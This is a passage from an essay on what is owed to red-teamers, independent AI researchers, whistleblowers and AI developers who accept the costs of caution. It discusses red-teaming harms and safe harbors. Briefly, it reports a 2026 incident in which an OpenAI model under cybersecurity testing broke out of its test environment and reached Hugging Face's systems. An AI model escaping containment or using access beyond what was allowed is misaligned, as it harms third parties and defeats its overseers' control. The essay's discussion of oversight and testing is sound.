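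An organisation can also warn applicants what the job involves, limit the hours, provide tools that blur images or mute sound, and supply prepared prompts. One red-teamer whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed liked working from a list of prompts because she could tell herself, "I didn't come up with this". A list won't cover every attack, and some moderators need to see an image unfiltered to understand it, so testers should be able to choose which tools they use.

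Sharing the exposure also takes planning. In Anthropic's 2022 project, about 50 people produced roughly 80% of the 38,961 conversations, or about 620 each, compared with an average of 28 for everyone else. A cap on conversations per person would have spread the work more evenly, but would also have cut the earnings of those who did the most. Managers can instead give each tester a mixture of disturbing and ordinary projects, as Pendse and colleagues suggest. Rotating testers also helps if the harm builds up slowly.

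A team can also share responsibility for what it writes. If five people write a racist character together, none of them has to wonder what it reveals about their own imagination. Abuse aimed at a particular group is the hardest material to share, because members of that group often recognise subtle insults that others miss. Taking equal turns would waste their knowledge, but if they did all of this work, the people it hurts most would have the greatest exposure. They could design the tests and judge the difficult cases while others do the repetitive work, and the developer could pay them extra for their expertise.

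Compensation should include treatment for anyone who needs it, and individual coping techniques are no substitute. Five of the nine red-teamers in Zhang and colleagues' survey had used professional support. Some moderators avoid company counsellors because they fear that what they say will reach their employer, so an independent provider would be better. Testers should also be able to get treatment without suing. Social media companies have paid tens of millions of dollars in settlements to moderators with post-traumatic stress disorder.

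Pendse and colleagues suggest an organisation for red-teamers modelled on the American actors' union, whose members can get health insurance while working for one studio after another. Actors qualify by earning about $27,540 or working more than 106 days. At $18 an hour, a tester would have to work 1,530 hours to earn that much, so a fund for testers should count days or set a much lower earnings threshold. With a common fund, a tester whose symptoms appear after a contract ends doesn't have to work out which of five developers caused them.

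Developers have accepted part of this in principle. According to Pendse and colleagues, OpenAI recognises the need for mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent in its account of its work with outside red-teamers. Testers would be safer if their contracts guaranteed these.

### Researchers outside the companies

An independent researcher can lose much of her work even if she never sees anything disturbing. Suppose she finds a way to make a popular model help with fraud, and the developer suspends her account for breaking its terms of service. She loses that project and every other one she runs on the same model.

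Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, argued in detail for the protection that the open letter of March 2024 requested. They reported that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or any chance to appeal. In their experience, and that of colleagues they had talked to, fear of suspension led researchers to study milder problems, delay their work, or share findings only with close contacts. This evidence was informal and came from people with an interest in the outcome, but it is plausible that someone who depends on a company's model will hesitate to embarrass the company.

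Their proposal had two parts. Under a legal safe harbor, a developer would promise not to take legal action against good-faith research that followed published rules for testing and disclosure. Under a technical safe harbor, it would promise not to suspend the researcher's account for that work. Both are necessary because a developer can end a project without suing, by closing the researcher's account.

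Criminals might claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues suggested that developers either let trusted universities or nonprofit organisations decide who qualifies, or explain suspensions and allow appeals. Having a university vouch for people would also make it harder for a company to admit only researchers it expects to be friendly. But it might exclude capable people who have no institution, so a fair system would need appeals as well.

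Some legal protection already existed in 2024. US Department of Justice guidance from 2022 advised against prosecuting good-faith security research. *FLARE-AI* (2026) adds that American copyright rules contain limited exemptions for research on protected systems, and that policy initiatives by the European Union and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, promote immunity for researchers who follow authorised disclosure procedures. Because these measures grew out of computer security, they fit someone who breaks into a server better than someone who persuades a chatbot to write racist abuse. Longpre and colleagues had to broaden the Justice Department's definition of good-faith research to include the latter.

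*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) still recommended safe harbors covering both lawsuits and suspensions, for researchers who can show that they met the conditions. It also pointed out that developers can act before any legislation by publishing permission to test, providing a channel for reports, and committing by contract not to retaliate. A contract is much better than a statement of goodwill, because a developer is most likely to regret its promise just after a researcher finds something embarrassing. But a developer can give up only its own claims, so researchers would still need the law to protect them from prosecutors and other companies.

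A safe harbor removes a danger that the developer itself created, so it is more like a nurse's mask than hazard pay. It doesn't pay a researcher for her work. If the developer uses her finding to fix its model, it should at least credit her, and it should probably pay her too if it would have paid a consultant for the same information.

### Three testers and their claims

Suppose three people spend a weekend making the same model write violent threats, and none of them sleeps properly for the next month. Laura is a salaried tester at the developer. Peter works through an outside vendor, which pays him $9 for each set of five conversations. Samir is a student who volunteers at a public testing event the developer organised.

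Laura has the simplest claim. The developer chose the work and gets the results, so it owes her treatment and paid time to recover. It should also have let her turn down subjects she couldn't face. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) note in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* that employees may not be able to refuse a red-teaming request. If the company hired Laura as a programmer and later moved her to threats and abuse, she can hardly have agreed to this risk when she took the job. If it hired her as a red-teamer, told her what to expect and paid her more because of it, her salary may compensate her for ordinary unpleasantness, but not for an illness.

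Her teammates also owe her help, because they share her aim and depend on her work. They should take their turn with the worst subjects and make time to talk after a bad session. Confidentiality agreements can discourage such talk. Pendse and colleagues point out that an agreement may cover the faults testers find without covering how the testers feel. The developer should tell Laura in writing that she is free to talk about how she feels, including to people outside the company.

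Peter needs the same protection, but he is paid by the set, so he loses money when he rests. At two sets an hour he earns $18. If he rests for 15 minutes after each half-hour set, he finishes one set every 45 minutes and earns only $12, so protecting himself costs him $6 an hour. Free counselling would also cost him income, because he earns nothing while he is there, and he may not be able to get it at all. One worker told Zhang and colleagues that well-being sessions were "not for vendors".

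The vendor should pay Peter for breaks and for sessions with a counsellor. But it may have won the contract by offering the lowest price, and the developer decides what Peter has to write. The developer should therefore require these protections in the contract and pay enough to cover them. It should also limit each person's exposure, because Peter has probably never met the other contractors and can't ask them to take a turn. Only the developer or the vendor can see that he has done 600 conversations while someone else has done 30.

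Samir has received no wage that could have covered any of the risk. More than 2,000 volunteers tested AI models at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023, and the organisers made it easy enough for novices and children to join in. The organisers of an event like that should warn people clearly, keep children away from the worst subjects, and make it easy to stop. In *Going PLACES* (2026), a project in which students tested image generators, the organisers warned the students in person about distressing content and gave them an extensive list of outside sources of psychological support.

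A list is a good start, but Samir may still have to pay for the help it leads him to. If one volunteer in a hundred needs eight sessions with a therapist at $150 each, the total for 2,000 volunteers is $24,000, or $12 per volunteer. The developer asked for the work and can easily afford that.

Other people benefit from all three testers' work. Users can contribute through the price they pay for the model, provided the developer spends the money on the testers. The wider public can contribute by extending workplace protections to people like Peter, and by paying for health services that will treat Samir if the developer doesn't.

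### Whether automation pays the debt

Developers could avoid many of these harms by having AI systems attack one another. Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, accept that automation can save money and spare people distress, but think it should support human testers rather than replace them. Some workers interviewed for *AURA* in 2023 were confident that machines couldn't do their jobs. AI systems have become far more capable since then, so developers now have less reason to give people disturbing tasks that a model can do just as well.

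People may still have to read the results of automated red-teaming. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) describes simulated tests with no human participants, but the researchers read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm while reviewing the models' output. They warn that people who review automated tests face exposure similar to that of manual red-teamers. Reviewers do not have to invent the material, which may ease the guilt even if the images stay with them.

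Automation can also concentrate the worst material on fewer people. Suppose ten reviewers read 10,000 outputs a month, of which 100 are extreme. Each reads 1,000 outputs, including 10 extreme ones. The developer then automates the review of 9,000 milder outputs and keeps only two reviewers. Each now reads 500 outputs, half as many as before, but 50 of them are extreme. Even if the system also handled half the extreme outputs, each reviewer would see 25, and the developer would have to keep five reviewers to bring that back down to 10.

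Zhang, Suh and colleagues think early automation may have led to harsher treatment of content moderators, because companies expected them to work faster without giving them more support. Pendse and colleagues fear that automated red-teaming will leave people with whatever the machines handle badly, which could be stranger and more disturbing than what testers see now. Better systems could prove that prediction wrong. In the meantime, a developer should count the extreme cases each person sees as well as the total hours, and use some of the money it saves through automation to keep enough reviewers.

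None of this meets the obligation to people who have already done the work. Anthropic published the conversations its crowdworkers wrote in 2022 partly so that others could explore automated methods. If one of those workers still has nightmares, automated testing developed from her conversations may protect the next tester from the same harm, but she still needs treatment. If anything, her claim to it is stronger because the developer and later testers still benefit from her work.

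## What is owed to whistleblowers

Unlike red-teamers, who take risks at developers' request, whistleblowers almost always take them unasked. Suppose Ruth's client ignores her report and prepares to release the model. The head of the consultancy doesn't want to lose the account, so he tells the evaluators to move on to other work. Two of Ruth's colleagues agree with him, and the third wants to wait. Ruth takes the finding to the state attorney general, and a month later the consultancy dismisses her.

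When she signed the report, all four colleagues wanted the warning to go out, and somebody had to put a name to it. This time she decided alone and against the others' wishes, so they may now argue that she should bear the consequences alone. She can't look to her employer for help either, since it caused the loss.

### Whether she is still part of the effort

Ruth's colleagues didn't choose this, but she is still pursuing their shared goal. Suppose four people search a valley for a lost child. At dusk three of them go home, and the fourth carries on up the ridge. She is still looking for the child, though the others didn't send her there. Similarly, the evaluators wanted the client to act on their finding, and Ruth tried another way to achieve that when the one they had agreed on failed.

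They might have agreed at the start never to take a finding outside the firm. In that case Ruth has broken an agreement as well as ignored their advice, and they have more reason to refuse to cover part of her lost salary. But the people a nerve agent could kill never made that agreement, so it can't cancel their claim to a warning.

Some test is necessary, because anyone who leaks a company's secrets can call it safety work. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) recommends that the law protect a disclosure if a reasonable person with similar expertise would have believed the same thing in the same circumstances. This is also a good test of whether someone who acts alone is still acting within the joint effort. It should apply to what she does as well as what she believes, much as general average covers only reasonable sacrifices. Ruth would be right about the danger but fail the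 test if she proved her point by posting the model's instructions online, because that would make the danger worse.

Ruth's belief can be reasonable even if her colleagues don't share it, since two competent chemists can read the same instructions and reasonably disagree. A colleague who doubts the finding may stay out of it, but he shouldn't treat her as a traitor for acting on a belief he can see is reasonable.

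### What whistleblowers stand to lose

OpenAI wanted Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left the company in 2024, to sign a lifelong agreement not to disparage it. He refused. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he risked nearly $2 million in vested equity, meaning a stake in the company that was already his. OpenAI backed down after the press covered the case.

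If a company offers departing staff extra money to keep quiet, they can decide whether to accept. Threatening to take back what they have already earned is worse. It is coercive by Giubilini and Savulescu's definition, because people have a right to leave with their earnings and still say what they think.

Kokotajlo took a large risk that benefited other people, though he apparently didn't suffer the loss. In June 2024 he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that the secrecy terms they had signed were so sweeping that they could not take their worries to anyone outside the companies. *AI Whistleblower Defense Grants*, by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders, credits Kokotajlo's disclosure, the letter and a complaint to the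 US financial regulator with prompting OpenAI and Anthropic to cancel restrictive non-disparagement agreements. Former employees who now criticise either company are using a freedom that he risked his equity to win. Even Simmons, who thinks people owe nothing for a benefit they merely receive, could say that these critics have accepted this one. They could reciprocate by supporting the next person who refuses to sign.

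Most whistleblowers have less than $2 million at stake, but the costs can still be more than they can afford. AIWI puts legal fees in retaliation cases at $20,000 to $200,000. It also says, without naming a study, that whistleblowers go on to earn 7 to 10% less a year on average. If that figure is roughly right, someone on Ruth's salary of $150,000 would lose $10,500 to $15,000 a year, or up to a full year's pay over ten years.

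Much of what a whistleblower at a large AI company would lose is equity. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data in which the median engineer at Anthropic receives about $557,000 a year, 44 to 57% of it in equity. An award that replaced only the salary would leave out roughly $245,000 to $317,000 for each year of lost work. The former xAI engineer suing the company over his dismissal also says he forfeited equity, according to *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*.

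Foreign employees may also lose their visas, and with them the chance to fight the case in person. Ruth's colleagues could lend her money for rent, but only the government can let her stay in the country. Ganz and Koch think it should let such whistleblowers stay temporarily if there is reasonable cause to believe their claim.

Some whistleblowers do well afterwards. AIWI mentions Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer who exposed faults in the company's image generator and still works there, and William Saunders, who signed the 2024 letter and now works at Anthropic. But AIWI is trying to show hesitant insiders that speaking up can make a difference, so its examples are probably more encouraging than most cases.

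### Proving the reason for a dismissal

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who had opposed its decision to allow sexual content in ChatGPT. Landymore, writing for the website Futurism, reports both sides' accounts from the *Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI says that Beiermeister sexually discriminated against a male employee and that her departure "was not related to any issue she raised". She calls the allegation "absolutely false". According to Sayidali and colleagues, she had also raised concerns about child safety, and OpenAI dismissed her within weeks of her objections.

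Nobody outside the company can tell from these statements who is right. An employer that wants to punish a critic can usually find another reason to give, and an employee who has misbehaved can blame her dismissal on her criticism. Courts can't always discover the truth either, but the law can determine which side loses when the truth is unclear.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in Congress in May 2025, would place more of that burden on the employer. An employee would have to show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the dismissal. Under the standard Ganz and Koch recommend, the employer could then avoid liability only by showing with "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway.

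Suppose a judge finds that Ruth's report contributed to her dismissal, but thinks it 60% likely that the consultancy, which was short of work, would have let her go anyway. Ruth would lose if she had to prove that she would otherwise have kept her job, but she would win under the two-step standard, because 60% falls well short of the clear and convincing evidence the consultancy would need. That seems fair, since the consultancy knows why it dismissed her and has all the records.

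Ganz and Koch also want the law to presume retaliation when an employer acts against someone within 90 days of a report, as California's SB 497 does. An employee who expects to lose her job for misconduct might then report something to gain protection. But the employer could rebut the presumption, for example with complaints about her recorded before the report. The presumption would be less useful against an employer willing to wait more than 90 days to act.

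Winning in court may not deter the next employer. The federal bill provides for reinstatement, compensation and double back pay with interest. If Ruth was out of work for a year, her doubled back pay would be $300,000, which the consultancy might pay to keep a client worth $2 million a year. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) propose fining organisations up to 1% of their worldwide annual revenue for each violation. The maximum would be $50 million for a developer with revenue of $5 billion but only $100,000 for a consultancy with revenue of $10 million, so the fine would deter the client much more than Ruth's employer.

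### Dangers that no law forbids

Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct. The 2024 letter objected that these laws didn't help its signers, because the dangers they feared weren't illegal yet.

California's SB 53 filled part of this gap. Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, as Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains. But it protects reports of danger only if the danger is catastrophic, with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. If an engineer found a fault that could shut down a group of hospitals, and she expected 20 deaths and $300 million in losses, her warning would fall below both thresholds. She would also have to estimate the damage in advance,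 and a small change in her assumptions could decide whether the law covered her.

An incident in the summer of 2026 showed how much the threshold leaves out. An OpenAI model undergoing cybersecurity tests broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a software company. SB 53 did not apply, as Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Sayidali and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether any existing law would have protected an employee who had foreseen the breakout and warned the government. SB 53 also covers only certain safety staff. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) blames late amendments for narrowing eligibility.

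The federal bill would protect someone who reported a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if the danger was not catastrophic and no one had broken a law. For decades, federal law has protected government employees who report such dangers, so courts already know how to apply the phrase. According to LawAI, a research organisation, the bill also covers reports of security weaknesses that could let foreign countries or other bad actors steal a company's models.

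However, the bill adds a condition that the company must have failed to "appropriately respond" to the danger. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to remove this because an employer could point to almost any response, even a cosmetic one. The condition may be meant to give companies a chance to repair a fault before staff go to the government, but the bill protects internal reports too. An employee who tells her manager about a danger on the day she discovers it can't yet show that the company has responded badly, so the condition could leave her unprotected for doing what a considerate employee would do.

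In June 2026 Senators Grassley and Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. The original bill and the amendment were still proposals on 20 August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues urged Congress to improve them.

### Outside evaluators and people doing their jobs

Ruth's finding would meet California's threshold, since a nerve agent can kill far more than 50 people. But SB 53 probably wouldn't help her, because she works for a consultancy, not the developer.

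The federal bill covers independent contractors and former employees, but Gitau and colleagues point out that an outside evaluator usually has a contract only with the organisation that employs her. Suppose the client tells the consultancy that it will take its business elsewhere unless Ruth goes. She may have a claim against the consultancy for giving in, but under the bill she would have none against the client. Gitau and colleagues would protect anyone a developer has given access to a non-public system under a written agreement, and would extend the ban on retaliation to any party whose contract lets it influence the evaluator's work. That is surely right, because otherwise a developer could avoid liability by asking someone else to punish the evaluator.

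A law that defines whistleblowers too narrowly can leave some of them unprotected, as happened in finance. After the Enron accounting scandal, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protected employees of publicly traded companies who reported fraud. The Department of Labor dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many of them because the whistleblower worked for a private subsidiary. Congress extended the act to subsidiaries in 2010, and the Supreme Court later held that it also covered contractors' employees, but these changes came too late for people who had already reported fraud and lost their cases.

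Safety staff have a different problem, because they report dangers as part of their ordinary work. Ganz and Koch call this "duty speech", and warn that an employer may argue that someone who was "merely doing their job" isn't a whistleblower. If a court accepted that argument, Ruth would have had no protection when she signed the original report, and would have gained some only by reporting the danger outside the firm. The law would then encourage people to report dangers externally before trying to resolve them within the firm.

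However, protecting duty speech could make safety researchers nearly impossible to dismiss. A researcher might write a critical report every week. If each one created a new 90-day presumption of retaliation, the company would have to meet a high standard of proof whenever it dismissed her, even for bad work. One solution, which would still cover Ruth, would be to protect all such reports but apply the presumption only after the employer has rejected a warning or told someone to drop it.

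The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 disagree with the company about what their jobs allowed. One of them, Tomek Korbak, was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had invited to examine the Hugging Face incident. Korbak says the company told him, without details and never in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a post in which he wrote: "Talking to METR was my job." OpenAI told Huo that all three had violated its policies more than once, and that the mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

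In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter about their dismissal, Korbak, Wang and Balesni maintain that they stayed within their jobs while the company was still writing the rules for the investigation. They ask OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. This request is sensible whoever is right about the dismissals. Such rules would be a small burden on the company, and the remaining staff would know which conversations could get them dismissed. OpenAI could also more easily show that it had dismissed someone for breaking the rules.

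### Paying for a defence

Good laws don't help whistleblowers who can't afford to use them. AIWI lists three organisations that give AI whistleblowers free legal advice and grants. LASST pays legal costs in American cases about AI safety. Psst.org and The Signals Network work in other countries too, and can also help with mental health care, personal security, finding a new career and living expenses during a case.

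These funds are independent of the employer, and they let people who benefit from a warning contribute to its cost even if they never meet the person who gave it. But each fund can turn down any case, and they usually don't cover long-term living expenses. For Ruth, their help is closer to charity than to a debt she could collect. She may not know whether a fund will help her until she asks, and by then she may already have told her manager about the danger. AIWI advises people to speak to a lawyer before they do anything, even inside the company.

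Safety researchers could go further and set up a fund with fixed rules. If 1,000 of them each paid $200 a year, the $200,000 would cover ten cases at the bottom of AIWI's range of legal fees or one at the top. Members who met the reasonable-belief test would be entitled to have their defence paid for, up to some limit. Most researchers will never report anything to a regulator, so the fund would let them share the legal costs without having to take the risk of reporting themselves.

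### Five people who would speak together

Suppose five engineers at an AI company each know that managers removed a failed safety test from a report to the government. Each engineer estimates that the chance of dismissal is 50% for someone who speaks alone, 30% each for two who speak together, and 10% each for three or more. All five would accept at most a 10% risk, so each will speak only if at least two others do. None of them knows what the others think, and asking would be risky. So nobody speaks, even though all five would be willing to speak together.

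A trusted outsider can solve this problem. Each engineer privately leaves a statement with a lawyer, who may use it only if two others leave statements about the same matter. If the lawyer receives only one or two statements, he or she tells nobody. When a third arrives, the condition on each statement is met, and the lawyer can put the three engineers in touch. The remaining two engineers then have even less reason to hold back, because three people are already willing to speak.

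Psst.org offers a service of this kind. Workers can leave their concerns in "The Safe", and Psst can match similar ones for a possible joint disclosure.

Matching doesn't remove all the danger. If only six people saw the failed test, the managers can probably guess who talked. One of the three might back out at the last moment and leave the other two facing a 30% risk they never accepted. The lawyer should therefore ask each of them to confirm before giving any names to the government. Five statements also may not be independent evidence, since all the engineers may be relying on the same mistaken test.

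Matching also changes what the engineers owe each other. Before they are matched, they want the same thing but aren't yet pursuing it together, like the chemists who have never heard of each other. Once they agree to speak, each person's support makes the others safer, and they all know it. Anyone who then denies the story to save her own job wrongs the others as well as the public.

### What colleagues owe

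Ruth's colleagues advised her not to go to the attorney general, so they owe her less than if they had urged her on. She can't reasonably expect them to replace part of her salary. That responsibility falls mainly on the consultancy, which wronged her, and the public, which she was trying to protect.

The whistleblower's colleagues owe her the truth. If an investigator asks whether the model gave usable instructions, they should describe what they saw, including anything that counts against her. They owe her this even if they disapproved of her decision. Testimony from the colleague who doubted her might be the most valuable, because nobody could accuse him of taking her side.

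The law affects how much more Ruth can ask of a colleague. The federal bill would protect one who testified in an investigation, but Gitau and colleagues note that it doesn't clearly protect someone who helps another person make a disclosure. A colleague could therefore lose his job for helping Ruth check her figures before she goes to the attorney general. Until the law covers that kind of help, he has a better excuse for refusing it than for refusing to testify.

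Colleagues should also not shun her or pass on rumours about her, which can damage a career without anyone having to defend them. Jasmine Wang, another of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, said people inside the company were hearing "vague rumors internally to discredit us". Colleagues who don't know why someone left needn't assume she was in the right, but they can decline to repeat what they don't know to be true.

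Colleagues who agree with a whistleblower may owe her their signatures too. When several people believe the same warning and only one signs it, she alone takes the risk of giving a warning they all support. Because 13 people were behind the 2024 letter, their complaint was harder to dismiss as one person's grudge. Still, an equal duty to sign would be unfair. An engineer whose family would have to leave the country if she lost her job has a good reason not to sign, provided she helps in some less dangerous way. A colleague with savings and several job offers has much less excuse.

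### Loyalty

Ruth owes her employer loyalty, but the consultancy can't reasonably expect her to leave strangers in danger so that it can keep an account. Some people will say that she deserves no help because she was disloyal, but the loyalty she owes doesn't extend that far. It normally includes keeping her employer's secrets, so the consultancy can reasonably expect her not to sell its testing methods to a rival or complain about its clients at parties.

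Ruth's loyalty to her colleagues is harder to set aside. If the client leaves, the consultancy may have to dismiss ten people who had nothing to do with the decision, and she could have foreseen this. She owes them some care, though not silence about a nerve agent. She should give the firm a chance to act before she goes to anyone outside it, unless the danger is too urgent or her managers would destroy the evidence. Ruth did try the firm first, and it told her to drop the matter. She should also take only the documents she needs and leave out the names of colleagues who don't matter to the finding.

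Loyalty counts for more when someone wants to tell the public, because a newspaper will publish what a regulator could keep confidential. Ganz and Koch advise against protecting public disclosure in American laws because they say this would be unprecedented in the United States. But in the same month, Gitau and colleagues, including Ganz and Koch, recommended that the federal bill protect it when other channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. This rule may be harder to get through Congress, but it is better. If the attorney general did nothing and the client was about to release the model, the people at risk would have no other way to learn of the danger.

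### When the report is wrong

Suppose Ruth's finding turns out to be mistaken. A government chemist repeats the test and discovers that the instructions leave out an essential step. The client has delayed its release for two weeks for nothing, and Ruth has already lost her job.

Ruth's colleagues still owe her honest testimony and ordinary decency, as long as her belief was reasonable. A hotel guest who smells smoke and sets off the alarm has done the right thing even if the smoke came from burnt toast. If the law protected only accurate reports, someone who was 70% sure of a deadly danger would have a 30% chance of being unprotected, and might wait until she was certain. A group that wants early warnings has to accept some delays like the two lost weeks. If Eskens is right about failed rescues, the people Ruth tried to protect may owe her something too.

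But people who could easily have checked their concerns first have a weaker claim. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. If Ruth had time to use such a service and didn't bother, her colleagues could fairly say she had been careless with the client's money and their jobs. If she knew the report was false, she would have no claim at all and would owe compensation to the people she had harmed.

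In the less obvious opposite case, someone with no evidence publicly calls a model dangerous because he dislikes the company, and turns out to be right. Ganz and Koch would protect whistleblowers whatever their motive, so his dislike wouldn't count against him, but his lack of evidence would. People may be glad he gave the warning, but his colleagues had no good reason to support him at the time.

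### When a reward has already paid

American reward programmes pay some whistleblowers 10 to 30% of what the government recovers, according to AIWI, and people who report fraud under the False Claims Act can expect about $140,000 on average. Someone might therefore argue that whistleblowers take a risk for the chance of a reward, and that nobody owes them anything more.

Rewards of this kind rarely apply to AI safety. If Ruth's report stops the release of a dangerous model, the government may recover nothing, which would leave her with no reward to help pay her rent. The most useful warnings could earn the least, because they come before there are any damages to recover.

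Even a possible reward may not be worth the risk. Suppose she did have a one in four chance of $140,000, worth $35,000 on average. Her expected loss of salary is $30,000. If dismissal would also mean $20,000 in legal fees, the one in five chance of dismissal adds $4,000 to her expected loss, and the reward just covers the total of $34,000. If the fees would be $200,000, they add $40,000, and the reward covers only half of the $70,000 total.

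If the government actually paid Ruth $2 million, she couldn't ask anyone to help cover her lost salary of $150,000, because she would already have received far more than a fair return. She might even owe some of the reward to others. If a colleague lost his job for confirming her account and received nothing from the government, she should pay his rent.

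## What AI developers owe one another for the costs of caution

Companies can also lose by being careful, and their competitors often gain. Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, are about to release equally good models when each finds that its model sometimes helps people make explosives. Either could repair its model in two months, which would cost it $100 million in postponed sales. If only one made the repair, it would lose another $200 million as customers switched to its rival. Each repair is worth $80 million to each company, because a bombing that involved either model would damage the whole industry.

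| | Birch waits | Birch releases |
|---|---|---|
| Alder waits | Each gains $60 million | Alder loses $220 million, Birch gains $280 million |
| Alder releases | Alder gains $280 million, Birch loses $220 million | Neither gains or loses |

Alder and Birch both do better if both wait than if neither does. But each makes more money by releasing its model, whatever the other does. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, describes each company as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

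Reporting an incident can be just as unrewarding. A developer that admits its model broke into someone's computers damages its reputation, while its rivals learn what to check for and look safer because they reported nothing. A developer usually loses less by sharing a safety method, since it gives up only the advantage of being the one company that has the method.

Caution can also bring rewards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes a "Race to the Top" in which developers compete to be responsible. Amodei says he asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He also says Anthropic has often given up revenue or a large part of its lead. A developer that wants rivals to share these losses should first subtract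 what it gained in staff, customers and reputation.

### The slowdown of 2026

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) called on the whole AI industry to slow down. Amodei argued that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and that the agents that had attacked Hugging Face could have caused a catastrophe if they had been more capable. His plan had three steps: developers would give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

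According to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised the same day to match that commitment. Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed the essay but announced no similar commitments. On 25 September OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models, and three days later it said it would not release its newest one, GPT-6.1 Astra. It had also ruled out going public in 2026 because of safety concerns. Curry (2026), in *OpenAI’s 2026 IPO Delay*, thought this might give Anthropic more room for its own share sale.

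On 29 September leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control: companies should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. None of the four layers requires anyone to slow down, and the accord creates no new legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", but Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

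On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model, the stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Amodei considers the delay very substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He says Anthropic mainly wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft, and that no incident prompted the delay. OpenAI echoed his call for new rules (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*), but calling for rules is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model.

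### Sacrifice made or safety gained

Anthropic's six-week delay may have gained very little time. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), who reports the figure in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, says the group's model probably underestimates the effect slightly. The delay applies to one training run, and the company's other research continues.

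Anthropic has also promised, as an experiment, not to use each new leading model for research on more capable AI during the first 14 days after training it. This may do more good than the longer delay. The same group predicts that if Anthropic kept to the rule while AI took over more and more of its research, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, by 37 days. A 60-day wait would delay it by only 126 days, because researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is nearly as good.

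Suppose a rival wants to give Anthropic a fair return for the training delay. If the return should match Anthropic's sacrifice, the rival owes a delay of about six weeks. If it should match the safety gained, the rival only has to postpone the danger by another two or three days. It could do this by waiting two or three days after each new model, assuming that the effect of a waiting period is roughly proportional to its length.

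Neither the developer's sacrifice nor the safety gained is enough by itself to measure what others owe it. A developer that closed its offices for a month to no purpose would sacrifice a lot, but nobody would owe it anything. Measuring only the safety gained makes the debt depend on a forecast, and this forecast covers only part of the benefit. If Anthropic used the six weeks to prevent the theft of a dangerous model, that could matter far more than two or three days.

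General average, the maritime rule, offers a way to combine the two measures, since it covers only reasonable sacrifices and no owner pays more than the value of its property that reached port. By analogy, a developer could claim the amount it lost by delaying if it could reasonably expect the delay to make people safer. No rival would owe more than it gained, so Birch would owe Alder at most $280 million, however much Alder lost.

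Even the loss can be hard to establish. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report that Parekh (2026) relays in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. One morning's price doesn't show that the delay did no financial harm, especially as the shares had fallen below their original price the week before, but the rise would make it awkward to claim compensation for lost value. A reader of StanislavKrym's post also wondered whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages anyway. The evaluators inside the company could check this, and rivals would be right to ask what they found before matching anything.

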